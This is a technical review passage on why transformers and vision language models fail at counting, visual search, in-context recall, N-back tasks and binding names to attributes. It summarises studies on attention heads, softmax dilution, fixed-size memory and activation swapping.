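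The measurement links similarity to attention but does not show that this misplaced attention causes the wrong answers. Jia and colleagues, whose counting tests appear below, cite two 2026 studies that point to a later fault, in which a model's visual features contain the right count but the model misreads it when answering.

### Pointing at objects one by one

A vision language model can process objects one at a time by writing the coordinates of each before it answers. Molmo, a family of open vision language models, learned to do this from examples that showed which coordinates to write. Nothing in the training specified where the model's attention should go.

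Haputhanthri and colleagues found that attention nevertheless followed the pointing. Each transformer layer contains several attention operations that run side by side, called heads, and the weights a head gives to the parts of a picture form a map. While Molmo-7B wrote an object's coordinates, its attention settled on that object, then moved to the next one. The centre of attention matched the written coordinates most closely in layer 19.

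To test whether attention controls the pointing rather than only matching it, the researchers swapped attention maps. When the model was about to write one object's coordinates, they replaced its map with the map for another object and measured how much more likely the model became to write that other object's coordinates. The effect peaked sharply in layer 19 and came from a set of heads they named search heads. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL. Blocking even a few of these from attending to the picture lowered accuracy substantially, whereas blocking randomly chosen heads did not.

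The swaps also revealed how Molmo-7B keeps its place. Suppose it normally visits ten objects in a fixed order:

- If the third object's map is replaced with the seventh's, the model points at the seventh object and goes on to the eighth. It never returns to the fourth, fifth and sixth.
- If the seventh object's map is replaced with the third's, the model does not start again from the third. It goes on to the seventh and then the eighth.

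In both cases the model continues from the furthest object it has reached. This prevents it from counting everything twice, but it can still skip objects.

### What training to point changes

The failures might also come from too little practice at counting and searching. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this by further training two versions of Qwen2.5-VL. One learned to give the answer directly, while the other learned to write each object's coordinates, then its colour and shape, and finally the answer.

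For visual search, both versions trained on 2,000 pictures, each containing 50 objects, with at most one target. Both became almost perfect on such pictures. When the researchers added more targets, which should make it easier to find one, only the pointing version remained accurate. It had also learned to give the target more attention and the distractors much less.

For counting, the models were trained on pictures with up to ten objects and tested on pictures with 11 to 15. The pointing version did well on the larger numbers, but the accuracy of the direct version fell to 0%. Interference probably has little to do with that score, because a model that has never had to answer "eleven" may have learned that the answer is always ten or less. Practice at pointing evidently taught the other version a procedure that also worked for larger numbers.

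Pointing also makes the model write more, and the extra tokens alone might have helped. To check this, the researchers trained one version that wrote dots in place of the coordinates and another that described each object before locating it. Neither did as well as the version that wrote the coordinates just before the description. The untrained model had extremely low accuracy when asked to point.

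Photographs were harder. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 21,700 photographs with up to ten objects. The pointing version again did better than the direct one on larger numbers of objects, but both had difficulty even with numbers included in training. Each task also needed its own training examples with the correct coordinates, and producing these for every visual task would be impractical.

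Training a model to count in words does not guarantee accurate counts. According to *SITUATE* (2026), Alibaba trained the newer Qwen3-VL heavily on listing objects before counting them. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested its smaller version on pictures of dots. The model was right 52% of the time when it answered directly, but only 22% of the time when it reasoned step by step.

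### Models of 2026

The limit is much higher in the strongest models of 2026, although several smaller ones remain close to the limit that Campbell and colleagues found. In Wick's conjunction search with 32 letters, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were each right 98% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 54% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. These samples are small, and 98% means 49 out of 50 pictures.

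GPT-5.5 seems to have managed this by reasoning for longer. When the target was present, it wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each letter added to the picture. In feature search, it wrote almost no more. People's response times rise in the same way, which psychologists usually take as a sign that people inspect objects one by one. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) mentions a competing explanation, that people process the objects in parallel but with limited capacity. The extra tokens likewise may not mean that GPT-5.5 inspected the letters one by one.

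Claude Opus 4.8 shows that written reasoning is not always necessary. It looked for a black T among up to 31 black Ls, wrote only three or four tokens each time, and made no mistakes. But it failed a task that looks easier. When asked whether a picture of vertical bars contained a tilted one, it wrongly said yes in 49 of 100 cases. The bars were all alike, so these errors cannot have come from confusing colours or shapes.

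Jia and colleagues tested nine models on counting. The table gives each model's capacity, meaning the largest number of black dots up to which its count was exactly right at least 80% of the time. The models answered with only a number, though some did hidden reasoning first. The other columns give the share of photographs in which each model counted the objects exactly right.

| Model | Dots, at 80% correct (95% interval) | Photographs of 2–10 objects | Photographs of 8–80 objects |
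|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 74% | 22% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 59% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 62% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 66% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 71% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 67% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 74% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 92% | 51% |

Some of the intervals are very wide, so the order of the weaker models means little, but the gap between the two strongest Gemini models and most of the others is clear. Jia and colleagues did not test the largest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

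Gemini 3.7 Flash used hidden reasoning to count dots, typically 480 tokens per answer and about 3,100 when there were 150 dots. Google does not let users turn this reasoning off, so nobody outside the company can measure how many dots the model could count without it. OpenAI does let users turn reasoning off for GPT-5 mini, and doing so reduced the model's capacity from seven dots to two. The Qwen models used no hidden reasoning, and their capacity of six or seven dots is only slightly above the five objects that models managed in 2024.

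Reasoning helps only if the model actually counts. When Gemini 3.7 Flash had to reason in its visible answer about 80 dots or more, it counted row by row in six of 30 cases and was right every time. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number in each and added up the estimates. This gave the exact total eight times and fell short by about seven dots on average.

Jia and colleagues also let the models point by giving coordinates, where a program would draw a numbered tag before returning the picture. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's capacity rose from 7 dots to 20. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the dots fell from 48% to 18%. Its inaccurate tags explain this drop. On regular arrays, even the tags that counted as hits were typically 40 pixels from the centre of a dot whose radius was 14 pixels. Gemini 3.7 Flash missed the centre by only about one pixel, but it could already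 count the dots, so tagging didn't help. In crowded photographs, the models that could point accurately skipped objects far more often than they counted them twice. Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects and double-counted about four, as one would expect from a model that keeps its place the way Molmo-7B does.

Photographs are difficult in a different way for the models that did well on dots. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about every photograph with eight, nine or ten objects, but only about six of the ten photographs with seven. A limit on the number of objects would not produce that pattern, so some of those photographs were probably hard to interpret. In larger groups, the number of objects or the resulting crowding does seem to matter. The same model's accuracy fell from 75% with 8 to 15 objects to 20% with 61 to 80. *HoloCount* (2026), a broader counting test, reports failures by Gemini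 3.1 Pro in every category. One weakness it identifies in current models is that expectations from language override what is in the picture, which can happen even with few objects.

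## Attention compared with a fixed-size memory

A language model that reads a list of names and phone numbers has to store them so that it can later look up each number by name. A transformer keeps a separate key and value for every token, so its memory grows with the input. Some other language models add everything they read into a memory of fixed size, which takes the same amount of computation to read after a million tokens as after ten. All the items in such a memory share the same entries, much as the tasks in the multitasking studies shared hidden units. Transformers also lose accuracy as items accumulate, even though attention seems to avoid this sharing.

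### Adding every pair into one matrix

Let *kᵢ* be the key and *vᵢ* the value of the *i*-th pair. The simplest fixed-size memory multiplies each value by its key to make a table of numbers, and adds up the tables:

*M* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *vₙkₙ*ᵀ

To look up pair *j*, the model multiplies *M* by the key *kⱼ*. If every key has length one, the result is

*M kⱼ* = *vⱼ* + Σ (*kᵢ* · *kⱼ*) *vᵢ*, summed over all *i* other than *j*

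The sum is cross-talk from the other stored values, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the key the model looked up. If the keys for Ann and Bob overlap by 0.6, looking up Ann's number returns her value plus 0.6 times Bob's.

Keys at right angles to each other produce no cross-talk, but a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* of them. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a memory of this kind makes retrieval errors once it holds more than *d* pairs. For random keys, the squared overlap averages 1/*d*. If the values are unrelated and equal in size, the power of the noise relative to the signal is therefore about

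(*n* − 1) / *d*

With 65 pairs and *d* = 64, the noise is as strong as the signal. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) gives essentially the same ratio. But a trained model's keys are not random, and similar names may well have similar keys. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) therefore predicts capacity from the measured overlaps between keys instead of from *d* alone.

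Noise as strong as the signal would ruin an exact copy of the value. But a language model usually has to pick the next token from a fixed list, so the right value only has to match the result better than the other candidates do. If the values also have 64 dimensions, the noise spreads over all of them, and only about 1/64 of its power lies in the direction of any one candidate. In that direction, the noise is typically an eighth as large as the signal, so the model will usually pick correctly. According to *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), choosing from a fixed list raises the capacity from around *d* pairs to around *d*², apart from logarithmic factors.

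Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found similar scaling in trained networks. They used a recall task from *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), in which a network reads pairs of arbitrary tokens, each a key and a value, and then has to produce the values for some of the keys. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a network whose memory held *S* numbers could retrieve about *S*/32 pairs. Each doubling of the network's width quadrupled *S*, so the number of pairs it could retrieve rose from about 8 to 32 to 128. Adding parameters elsewhere made little difference. Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs presented increased, which fits growing interference better than a fixed number of slots.

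Newer designs also remove things from the memory. A forget gate shrinks all the values in the matrix a little before each addition. The delta rule looks up the memory's current value for the new key, subtracts some or all of it, and then writes the new value. If Ann changes her phone number, the new one can replace the old one. Attention keeps both, and *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that language models become less accurate as outdated values accumulate.

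### Keeping every pair separate

Attention gives every item a score, which measures how well its key matches the query. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the right item's score is higher than each of the *n* − 1 others by *g*, its weight is

*w* = *e*ᵍ / (*e*ᵍ + *n* − 1)

Attention dilution means that the right item's weight can shrink even when its score stays the same, because the total includes more items.

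| Gap *g* | Weight among 100 items | Weight among 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| 6.8 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 11.4 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

Keeping a weight of 0.9 requires a gap of ln(9(*n* − 1)), so having ten times as many items increases the gap by only about 2.3.

The wanted value can also stand out when its weight is small, because attention returns a mixture of all the values, and the unwanted ones largely cancel out if they are unrelated. Under the same assumptions as before, the power of the noise relative to the signal is (*n* − 1)/*e*²ᵍ, which is the formula for the fixed-size memory with *e*²ᵍ in place of *d*. At *g* = 5, *e*²ᵍ is about 22,000, so with 10,000 items the signal has about twice the power of the noise, although its weight is only 0.015. But the mixture is then very faint compared with the rest of the residual stream. The unwanted values also stop cancelling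 if they have something in common, as ten thousand phone numbers would.

Separate records take up more space when there are many pairs. With keys and values of 64 numbers each, every pair needs 128 numbers, while the matrix has 4,096 however many pairs it holds. The separate records are smaller for up to 31 pairs, but for 10,000 pairs they are more than 300 times as large.

### Why softmax cannot stay sharp at every length

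A model could escape dilution if its score gaps grew with the input. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that in a standard transformer they cannot grow forever:

1. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors it starts from lie within a bounded region.
2. Attention only averages vectors, and the other layers are continuous functions. Neither can produce arbitrarily large vectors from a bounded region, however long the input is.
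3. The scores therefore also have bounds. Let δ be the largest possible difference between two of them.
4. No item's weight can then exceed *e*^δ/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

The proof does not establish how long an input has to be before this matters. Veličković and colleagues gave Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, about 4,000 tokens of code and measured the spread of scores in each attention head. The average spread was 5.69, which lets a head give a single token at most about 7% of its weight. The largest was 14.78, which allows 99.8%. If the spread stayed the same in longer inputs, the head with the largest spread could still give one token half of its weight at 2.6 million tokens. Dilution therefore limits some heads severely at 4,000 tokens but would affect others only in much longer inputs. A head with a small spread may not need to single out one token.

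To see the effect on accuracy, the researchers trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets.

| Items in the set | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

The second row shows their own remedy, adaptive temperature. Dividing all scores by a temperature below one widens the gaps between them and sharpens attention. Adaptive temperature does this more strongly the more evenly the weights are spread. It helped only slightly here, probably because dilution was not the only problem. A larger set drawn from the same range contains more items nearly as large as the largest, so the head is more likely to give the wrong one the highest score. Sharper attention then makes the answer worse, which is also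 why a temperature of zero would not solve the problem.

Adaptive temperature worked better when the researchers built it into Gemma 2B and trained the model further on thirty algorithmic tasks, such as sorting. The model improved on nearly all of them. The researchers still call the method ad hoc because their proof also applies to it.

Some researchers instead multiply the scores by log *n*, which matches the rate at which the required gap grows. Sigmoid attention calculates each weight separately instead of dividing by a total, so additional items cannot reduce the weight on the right one. However, Veličković and colleagues warn that such methods make it harder to rank items. A model can also restrict attention to nearby tokens or to those with the highest scores. *SSA* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which a very large value in the input makes softmax put all its weight on one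 token, whether or not that token is relevant. Sharpening attention everywhere would make this worse.

### Copying and recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto cite two early comparisons, *Zoology* and *Repeat After Me* (a 2024 paper by Jelassi and colleagues on copying), as evidence that models with a fixed-size memory recall less from their input than transformers do, even when they predict ordinary text about as well. Fixed-size-memory models include linear attention, which uses the matrix described above, and state-space models such as Mamba, which update a fixed set of numbers in a similar way. The usual explanation was that their memory is too small.

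Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a transformer and four linear-attention models, each with 340 million parameters, on the same text to find out where their performance differs. They looked at rare two-token sequences that had already occurred in the same input, such as an unusual first name followed by a surname. The second token is easy to predict if the model can look up the first occurrence. The linear models did clearly worse than the transformer on these second tokens and about equally well on all others. The difference was largest when a rare token recurred after at least 512 tokens with the same token before it, and nearly disappeared when a different token came before it. Attention is therefore particularly good at using an exact cue to find something far back in the input.

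Such cues matter less in ordinary questions. The researchers replaced the answers in a set of documents, so a model had to read the document to answer correctly. The transformer gave the new answer 16% of the time and the best linear model 14%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words just before the answer in the document, the scores rose to 74% and 60%.

The size of the memory does not explain the gap. Lindqvist and Orvieto used the smaller networks to predict that a single layer of their language models could hold about 3,600 pairs in memory. When they trained such layers directly on recall, with 4,096 pairs in the input, the layers retrieved 3,442 with the delta rule and 3,018 without it. The linear language models had several of these layers but had not learned to use them in this way.

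Copying gave the same result. The researchers showed each model a passage twice and counted how often it correctly predicted the next token the second time. With passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer was right 95% of the time, while DeltaNet, a linear model that uses the delta rule, was right 56% of the time. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did barely better than it would have without seeing the passage first. After some training on copying, it reached 99.8% at that length with the same memory. The transformer became perfect up to 4,096 tokens but fell to 3% at 8,192, which was beyond the lengths in its training, whereas DeltaNet was still right 62% of the time at 16,384.

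Only 1.7% of the tokens in the training text rewarded recall, so ordinary training does little to teach it to a linear model. Training only on copying is too narrow. It reduced DeltaNet's accuracy on unseen text from 49% to 22%. Lindqvist and Orvieto had more success when they repeated some sentences within ordinary text and gave extra weight to tokens that the model predicted better with distant context. When they used this method for all of a linear model's training, the model extracted facts from documents with 49% accuracy, compared with 52% for a normally trained transformer, and became only slightly worse at predicting text. The method also improved the transformer, so the comparison shows that better training can bring a linear model close to a normally trained transformer, but not that the two designs are equal.

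### Models that combine both

Many recent models are hybrids, in which most layers use a fixed-size memory and a few use full attention. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models that varied in the kind of linear attention and the proportion of the two layer types. The proportion hardly affected scores on general language tests, but recall improved substantially with more full-attention layers. They recommend three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer, which was enough for the better hybrids to match a transformer's recall. The linear designs that worked best alone were not always the best in a hybrid.

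Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that full-attention layers share the work of retrieval with the other layers in two families of open hybrid models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0. They gave the models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. When they stopped Qwen3.5-9B after a given layer, its answers were no better than guessing until they included one particular full-attention layer, the reader.

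The linear layers just before the reader determine what it retrieves. Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the output of these layers at the last token from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Changing the query was enough, even though the text of the second prompt stayed the same. Without the first linear layer, accuracy fell to 5% or less in every model, even with all full-attention layers in place.

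The copied output worked because it contained a single request. The list also had only eight pairs, so the experiment does not show whether the linear layers could prepare several queries at once, or how well the reader would retrieve from a long list of similar keys.

### Attention and accuracy on the N-back task

Even with separate records, items can interfere through similar keys or in the residual stream, where every head adds its output to the same vector. Some tasks put little into each vector, though. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in simple letter tasks, each of a transformer's vectors probably needs to encode only one letter. To study how a transformer packs several items together, the researchers had to build one that forces the whole sequence through a single vector.

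Researchers can test both kinds of interference with the N-back task from psychology. A person sees a series of letters and has to say whether each one matches the letter *N* steps earlier. In the series T, R, K, R, the last letter is a match if *N* is 2, but not if *N* is 1 or 3. Both people and language models get worse as *N* increases, even though the whole series stays in the models' input.

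Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, suspected that attention becomes too spread out. They trained small transformers on series of 24 letters, 50 for each value of *N*. In models with one layer and one head, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of *N*. During training, attention gradually settled on the letter *N* steps back, and models that placed more of it there were more accurate. As *N* increased, attention became more evenly spread, as measured by the entropy of its weights. They concluded that this spreading might cause the decline in accuracy.

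The correlation between entropy and accuracy does not prove that spread-out attention causes the errors. Increasing *N* makes the task harder to learn, and a model that has learned less may have both lower accuracy and less focused attention. Accuracy and attention to the right letter also both improve as a model learns, so the link between them partly reflects training. Entropy measures only how evenly the attention weights are spread, not which letters receive them or what the model does with the result. To show causation, one has to sharpen the attention and see whether accuracy improves.

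Two years later, Gong (2026) did this in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* and largely rejected the earlier explanation. The paper measures performance by *d*′, which is zero for guessing and rises as a model separates matches from non-matches more clearly. When Gong sharpened the attention of the one-layer models, *d*′ fell for every *N* from 1 to 5. Splitting all attention between the current letter and the letter *N* steps back, the most precise attention possible, reduced *d*′ to about zero.

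This happens because a model with only one attention layer has no later step in which to compare the two letters. Its linear output receives a weighted sum of letter vectors, and if the weights are fixed, it cannot detect from that sum whether two letters match. The weights themselves must depend on whether the letters match, so some of the attention that looks stray is part of the calculation. In a model with two layers, the first can copy the earlier letter to the current position and the second can compare the two. With suitable position information, two-layer models showed no decline up to *N* = 6.

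A network with a fixed-size memory can also solve this task. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, did so for every *N* up to 6 with a memory of 512 numbers. With 32 numbers, its *d*′ fell from 8.2 at *N* = 1 to 1.8 at *N* = 6. The task requires remembering only the last few letters, so the network can discard the rest, whereas in the recall tests any pair might be needed later.

### Finding an item and using it

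Large pretrained models have far more than two layers but still get worse as *N* increases. Gong tested fifteen, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Their median *d*′ fell from 2.57 at *N* = 1 to 0.52 at *N* = 6. Most of their false alarms came from lures, which are letters that match the current one but are a step too near or too far. At *N* = 2, the models accepted 79% of these lures and only 4% of other wrong letters.

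Diluted attention does not seem to explain most missed matches. Gong found that when a model missed a match, the five heads that matter most for the task were usually still attending to the relevant item. In the median model, they attended elsewhere on 16% of misses at *N* = 2, and on 7% or 8% at *N* = 3 and 4. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is an exception, since its top heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at *N* = 2 and 51% at *N* = 3. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so measuring only the top five may be less informative for them.

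When the models accepted a lure, their attention was nearly always on the lure, as the dilution account would predict. Gong argues that the heads attend to the current letter wherever it occurred, and that the error comes later, when the model doesn't use the distance correctly. A probe of the models' internal vectors supports this, because it could tell matches from lures almost perfectly at *N* = 2 and 3, although the models' answers barely distinguished them.

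Gong then compared two ways of helping the models. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised *d*′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letter was at every position except the correct one raised it by 0.60, while removing the same amount of random information had no effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, *d*′ at *N* = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38, which was higher than its normal score at *N* = 2.

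This is good evidence that the other letters interfere with the answer, and that sharper attention in a few heads does not prevent it. It is weaker evidence about where the interference occurs. Gong had to know the right letter in order to blur all the others, and the blurring makes the task easier for a model that only checks whether the current letter has appeared before. The improvement could come from better selection of the item as well as from a cleaner vector afterwards. The tests also used only one task and models that are now old and small.

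### Learning what to store and what to retrieve

A person with several things in mind has to decide which new information to keep, what to file it under, and what to retrieve when needed. Neuroscientists call this gating, and some models of the brain have special circuits for it. A transformer has no such circuits, but Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) found that it can learn to do the same with keys and queries, in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory*.

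In one experiment, small two-layer transformers were trained on a task with two registers, each of which holds one symbol at a time. At every step, the model receives a register, a symbol and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. It must output whether the symbol matches the one last stored in that register. If the instruction is to store, the new symbol then replaces the old one.

The trained models encoded the instruction and the register in each symbol's key. Symbols marked "ignore" received 0.4% of the attention in the second layer, and stored symbols received 87%. When the researchers changed a symbol's key to what it would have been under an "ignore" instruction, attention moved away from that symbol every time. When they changed the register in the query, attention moved to the symbol stored in the other register. The old symbols were still in the input, but the models had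 learned keys and queries that kept attention on them low.

When each register had its own set of symbols, the models could often get the right answer without keeping track of the registers, and they did not learn to select by register. They got 77% or 89% of new combinations of symbol and register right, depending on the version of the task, compared with 99.7% for models trained on the full task with a few combinations held back for testing.

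Adding a third register lowered accuracy to 95.4%, from an average of about 98% with two, and twice as much training did not help. Running out of space cannot explain this small drop, because every symbol remained available. Models that had first learned the task with two registers did better, passing 95% within a few rounds of training on three. Earlier practice on the version with separate symbols helped much less. The models at first lacked a good method for managing the registers, and they could carry one over from an easier task.

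Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, tested the effect of load more directly. They gave a transformer full access to everything it had seen and varied only how many symbols it had to track at once, controlling for the task's surface complexity. The more symbols it had to track, the harder the task was to learn. They suggest that human memory limits may have a similar origin. Their result rules out lack of storage as the cause of the difficulty, but not interference, since similar keys or a crowded vector could make the task hard to learn.

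## Matching names to attributes in a text

Suppose a language model is given the text "Ann loves pie, Ben loves jam, Tim loves ale. What does Ben love?" A transformer stores a vector for every token, but the vector at "jam" helps answer the question only if it contains something that links it to Ben. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the vector at "jam" can contain information about Ben, but not the reverse. The link might be the name itself, or a label such as "second pair" that the vector at "Ben" also contains. The vector at the last token of the question must then contain the same name or label so that attention can find "jam".

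Both routes lead to the same answer, so researchers tell them apart by running the model on two prompts, copying the vectors at chosen tokens and layers from one run into the other, and checking how the answer changes. Zeng and colleagues used this method, called activation swapping, on hybrid models. Swapping tests whether the model uses the information in a vector, whereas a probe can only show that the information is there.

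### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks the two members of a pair with matching labels, which they called binding IDs. They mainly studied the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta. They told the model that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in.

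They first replaced the vectors at "France" with those from a prompt that had a different country in the same place. The model then named the new country's capital for Alice and still answered "Bangkok" for Bob. Whatever linked the country to Alice was therefore the same in both prompts, although the names and countries differed. This fits a simple sum, in which the *k*-th pair has the vectors

*name* + *b*ₖ and *attribute* + *b*′ₖ

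where *b*ₖ and *b*′ₖ are the matching labels. To isolate the labels, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the second and first country's vectors over 500 samples. The countries cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two labels. By adding it to one country's vector and subtracting it from the other's, they could exchange the labels without changing the countries.

| Labels exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
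|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| on the countries | 0% | 3% |
| on the names | 0% | 1% |
| on both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of labels made the model assign each person the other's city, and swapping both sets restored the right answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The labels seem to record the order of the pairs, but they do not depend on the model's position information for each token. When Feng and Steinhardt altered that information so that the two names seemed to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a part of the model's vectors that encodes whether a pair came first, second or third. Altering that part changed which attribute the model gave.

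The number of pairs a model can keep apart depends on how many labels it can distinguish. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the second pair's label with others in a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters. Accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, when the new label was close to the first pair's, but high when it was far away, even for mixtures of labels that the model had not produced itself. Many labels are therefore possible, but neighbouring labels become harder to tell apart as more of them share the same region. Feng and Steinhardt tested only two or three pairs, so they did not find out how many labels a model can distinguish.

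Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to match names to attributes. Whether binding IDs emerged depended on how diverse the training data was. Signs of them appeared even in simple networks without attention, so attention may not be necessary for such labels to develop.

### Position, associated word and pointer

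Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found that models combine three ways of finding an answer. For the question "What does Ben love?" they work as follows:

- **Position:** Ben is in the second pair, so the model retrieves the attribute from the second pair.
- **Associated word:** the model looks for the attribute whose vector contains "Ben". The paper calls this the lexical mechanism.
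- **Direct pointer:** the model has already picked up a pointer to the word "jam" and follows it. The paper calls this the reflexive mechanism.

The model needs the pointer when a question gives the attribute and asks for the name. To answer "Who loves jam?", it cannot look for a name whose vector contains "jam", because "Ben" comes before "jam" in the list and its vector cannot contain a later word. Instead, as the model reads the list, the vector at "jam" picks up a pointer to "Ben". The word "jam" in the question retrieves this pointer and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Ben".

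Normally all three lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts that separate them. With a fourth pair added to the running example, such prompts could be:

1. Ann loves pie, Ben loves jam, Tim loves ale, Sue loves tea. What does Ben love?
2. Tim loves jam, Ben loves pie, Ann loves tea, Sue loves ale. What does Ann love?

The researchers copied the last token's vector from the second prompt into the first, at a layer where the vector contained the signal for finding the answer but not yet the answer itself. The model's new answer shows which signal it used.

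| Signal the model follows | What the copied vector indicates | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| position | the third pair | ale |
| associated word | Ann | pie |
| direct pointer | the word "tea" | tea |
| none of them | – | jam |

"Tea" is also the right answer to the second prompt, so the copied vector might have contained the word itself. To rule this out, the researchers used second prompts whose answer, such as "cod", did not occur in the first prompt. The model then did not answer "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer to a missing word. It did answer "cod" when they copied the vector from one layer later, so it was able to name a word absent from the first prompt.

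The study covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians and their instruments. Two of the smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, did ten tasks, and the researchers also varied the number of groups in their lists from 3 to 20.

In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer for those at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers in the middle. There, the other two signals mattered more. The associated word dominated when the answer came last in its clause, as in "What does Ben love?", and the pointer dominated when the answer came first.

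### How the positional signal blurs

When the copied signal indicated a position in the middle of the list, Gemma 2 2B often answered from a nearby group instead, and less often from a more distant one. The signal became less reliable as the list grew. Results from probes suggest that this happened because the vectors of middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists. The first and last groups were easy to identify from their vectors. This pattern would be expected if labels become harder to distinguish as they crowd together.

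Longer lists also contain more tokens, which could have caused the blurring by itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as a list of 20. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups.

To describe how the signals combine, they fitted a formula for the score that the model gives to group *i*:

*Yᵢ* = *w*_pos · N(*i*; *P*, σ_P²) + *w*_lex(*L*) · [*i* = *L*] + *w*_ref(*R*) · [*i* = *R*]

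*P*, *L* and *R* are the groups indicated by position, the associated word and the pointer, and each *w* is the weight of a signal. A square bracket equals one if its statement is true and zero otherwise, so the associated word and the pointer each count towards only one group. N is a bell curve centred on *P*, so position also counts towards neighbouring groups. The curve is widest when *P* is in the middle.

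The researchers ran 150 swaps on Gemma 2 2B for each of the 8,000 combinations of *P*, *L* and *R*, and compared the formula's predictions with the model's average answers on combinations they had held back. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula scored 0.95. Replacing the bell curve with a single position lowered the score to 0.85. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability, because it assigns all the probability to one group, which is often the wrong one.

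The score of 0.95 reflects how well the formula describes a model's average answers when the signals conflict, not the share of its mistakes that the formula predicts. In an undisturbed prompt, the signals agree. When the researchers made position agree with the stronger of the other two signals, Gemma consistently gave the right answer. So a blurred position need not cause an error if another signal is intact.

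*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) examined the mistakes that seven models made when left undisturbed. A pair's place in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong, with a score between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Including the overlap between the names' vectors raised the score by less than 0.005. This counts against the simplest form of cross-talk, in which models confuse names because the names' vectors are similar. However, the wrong answers came from neighbouring pairs no more often than chance, so blurred position alone does not explain the mistakes either. The prompts had 256 tokens of unrelated text between the list and the question, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

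### How many pairs models can match

Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured capacity, which they defined as the number of pairs at which accuracy is halfway between its level with one pair and guessing. In eleven models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the parameter count to the power of 0.82, so a model ten times as large could handle between six and seven times as many pairs.

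A coarser set of tests, on models with up to 12 billion parameters, gave different results. Capacity in Pythia, an older family, stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million parameters to 12 billion. In Qwen2.5, it rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to the test's maximum of 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. Older models had a median capacity of 3 pairs and newer ones 16, so training methods may matter more than size. The exact numbers are not very reliable, since one model, OPT-1.3B, had a capacity of 10 in these tests and 38 in the others.

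Keeping half of its advantage over guessing is also a low standard for a model. On the steepest fitted curve, a model that has to keep 90% of that advantage can handle only about 30% as many pairs, and on the shallower curves it can handle even fewer.

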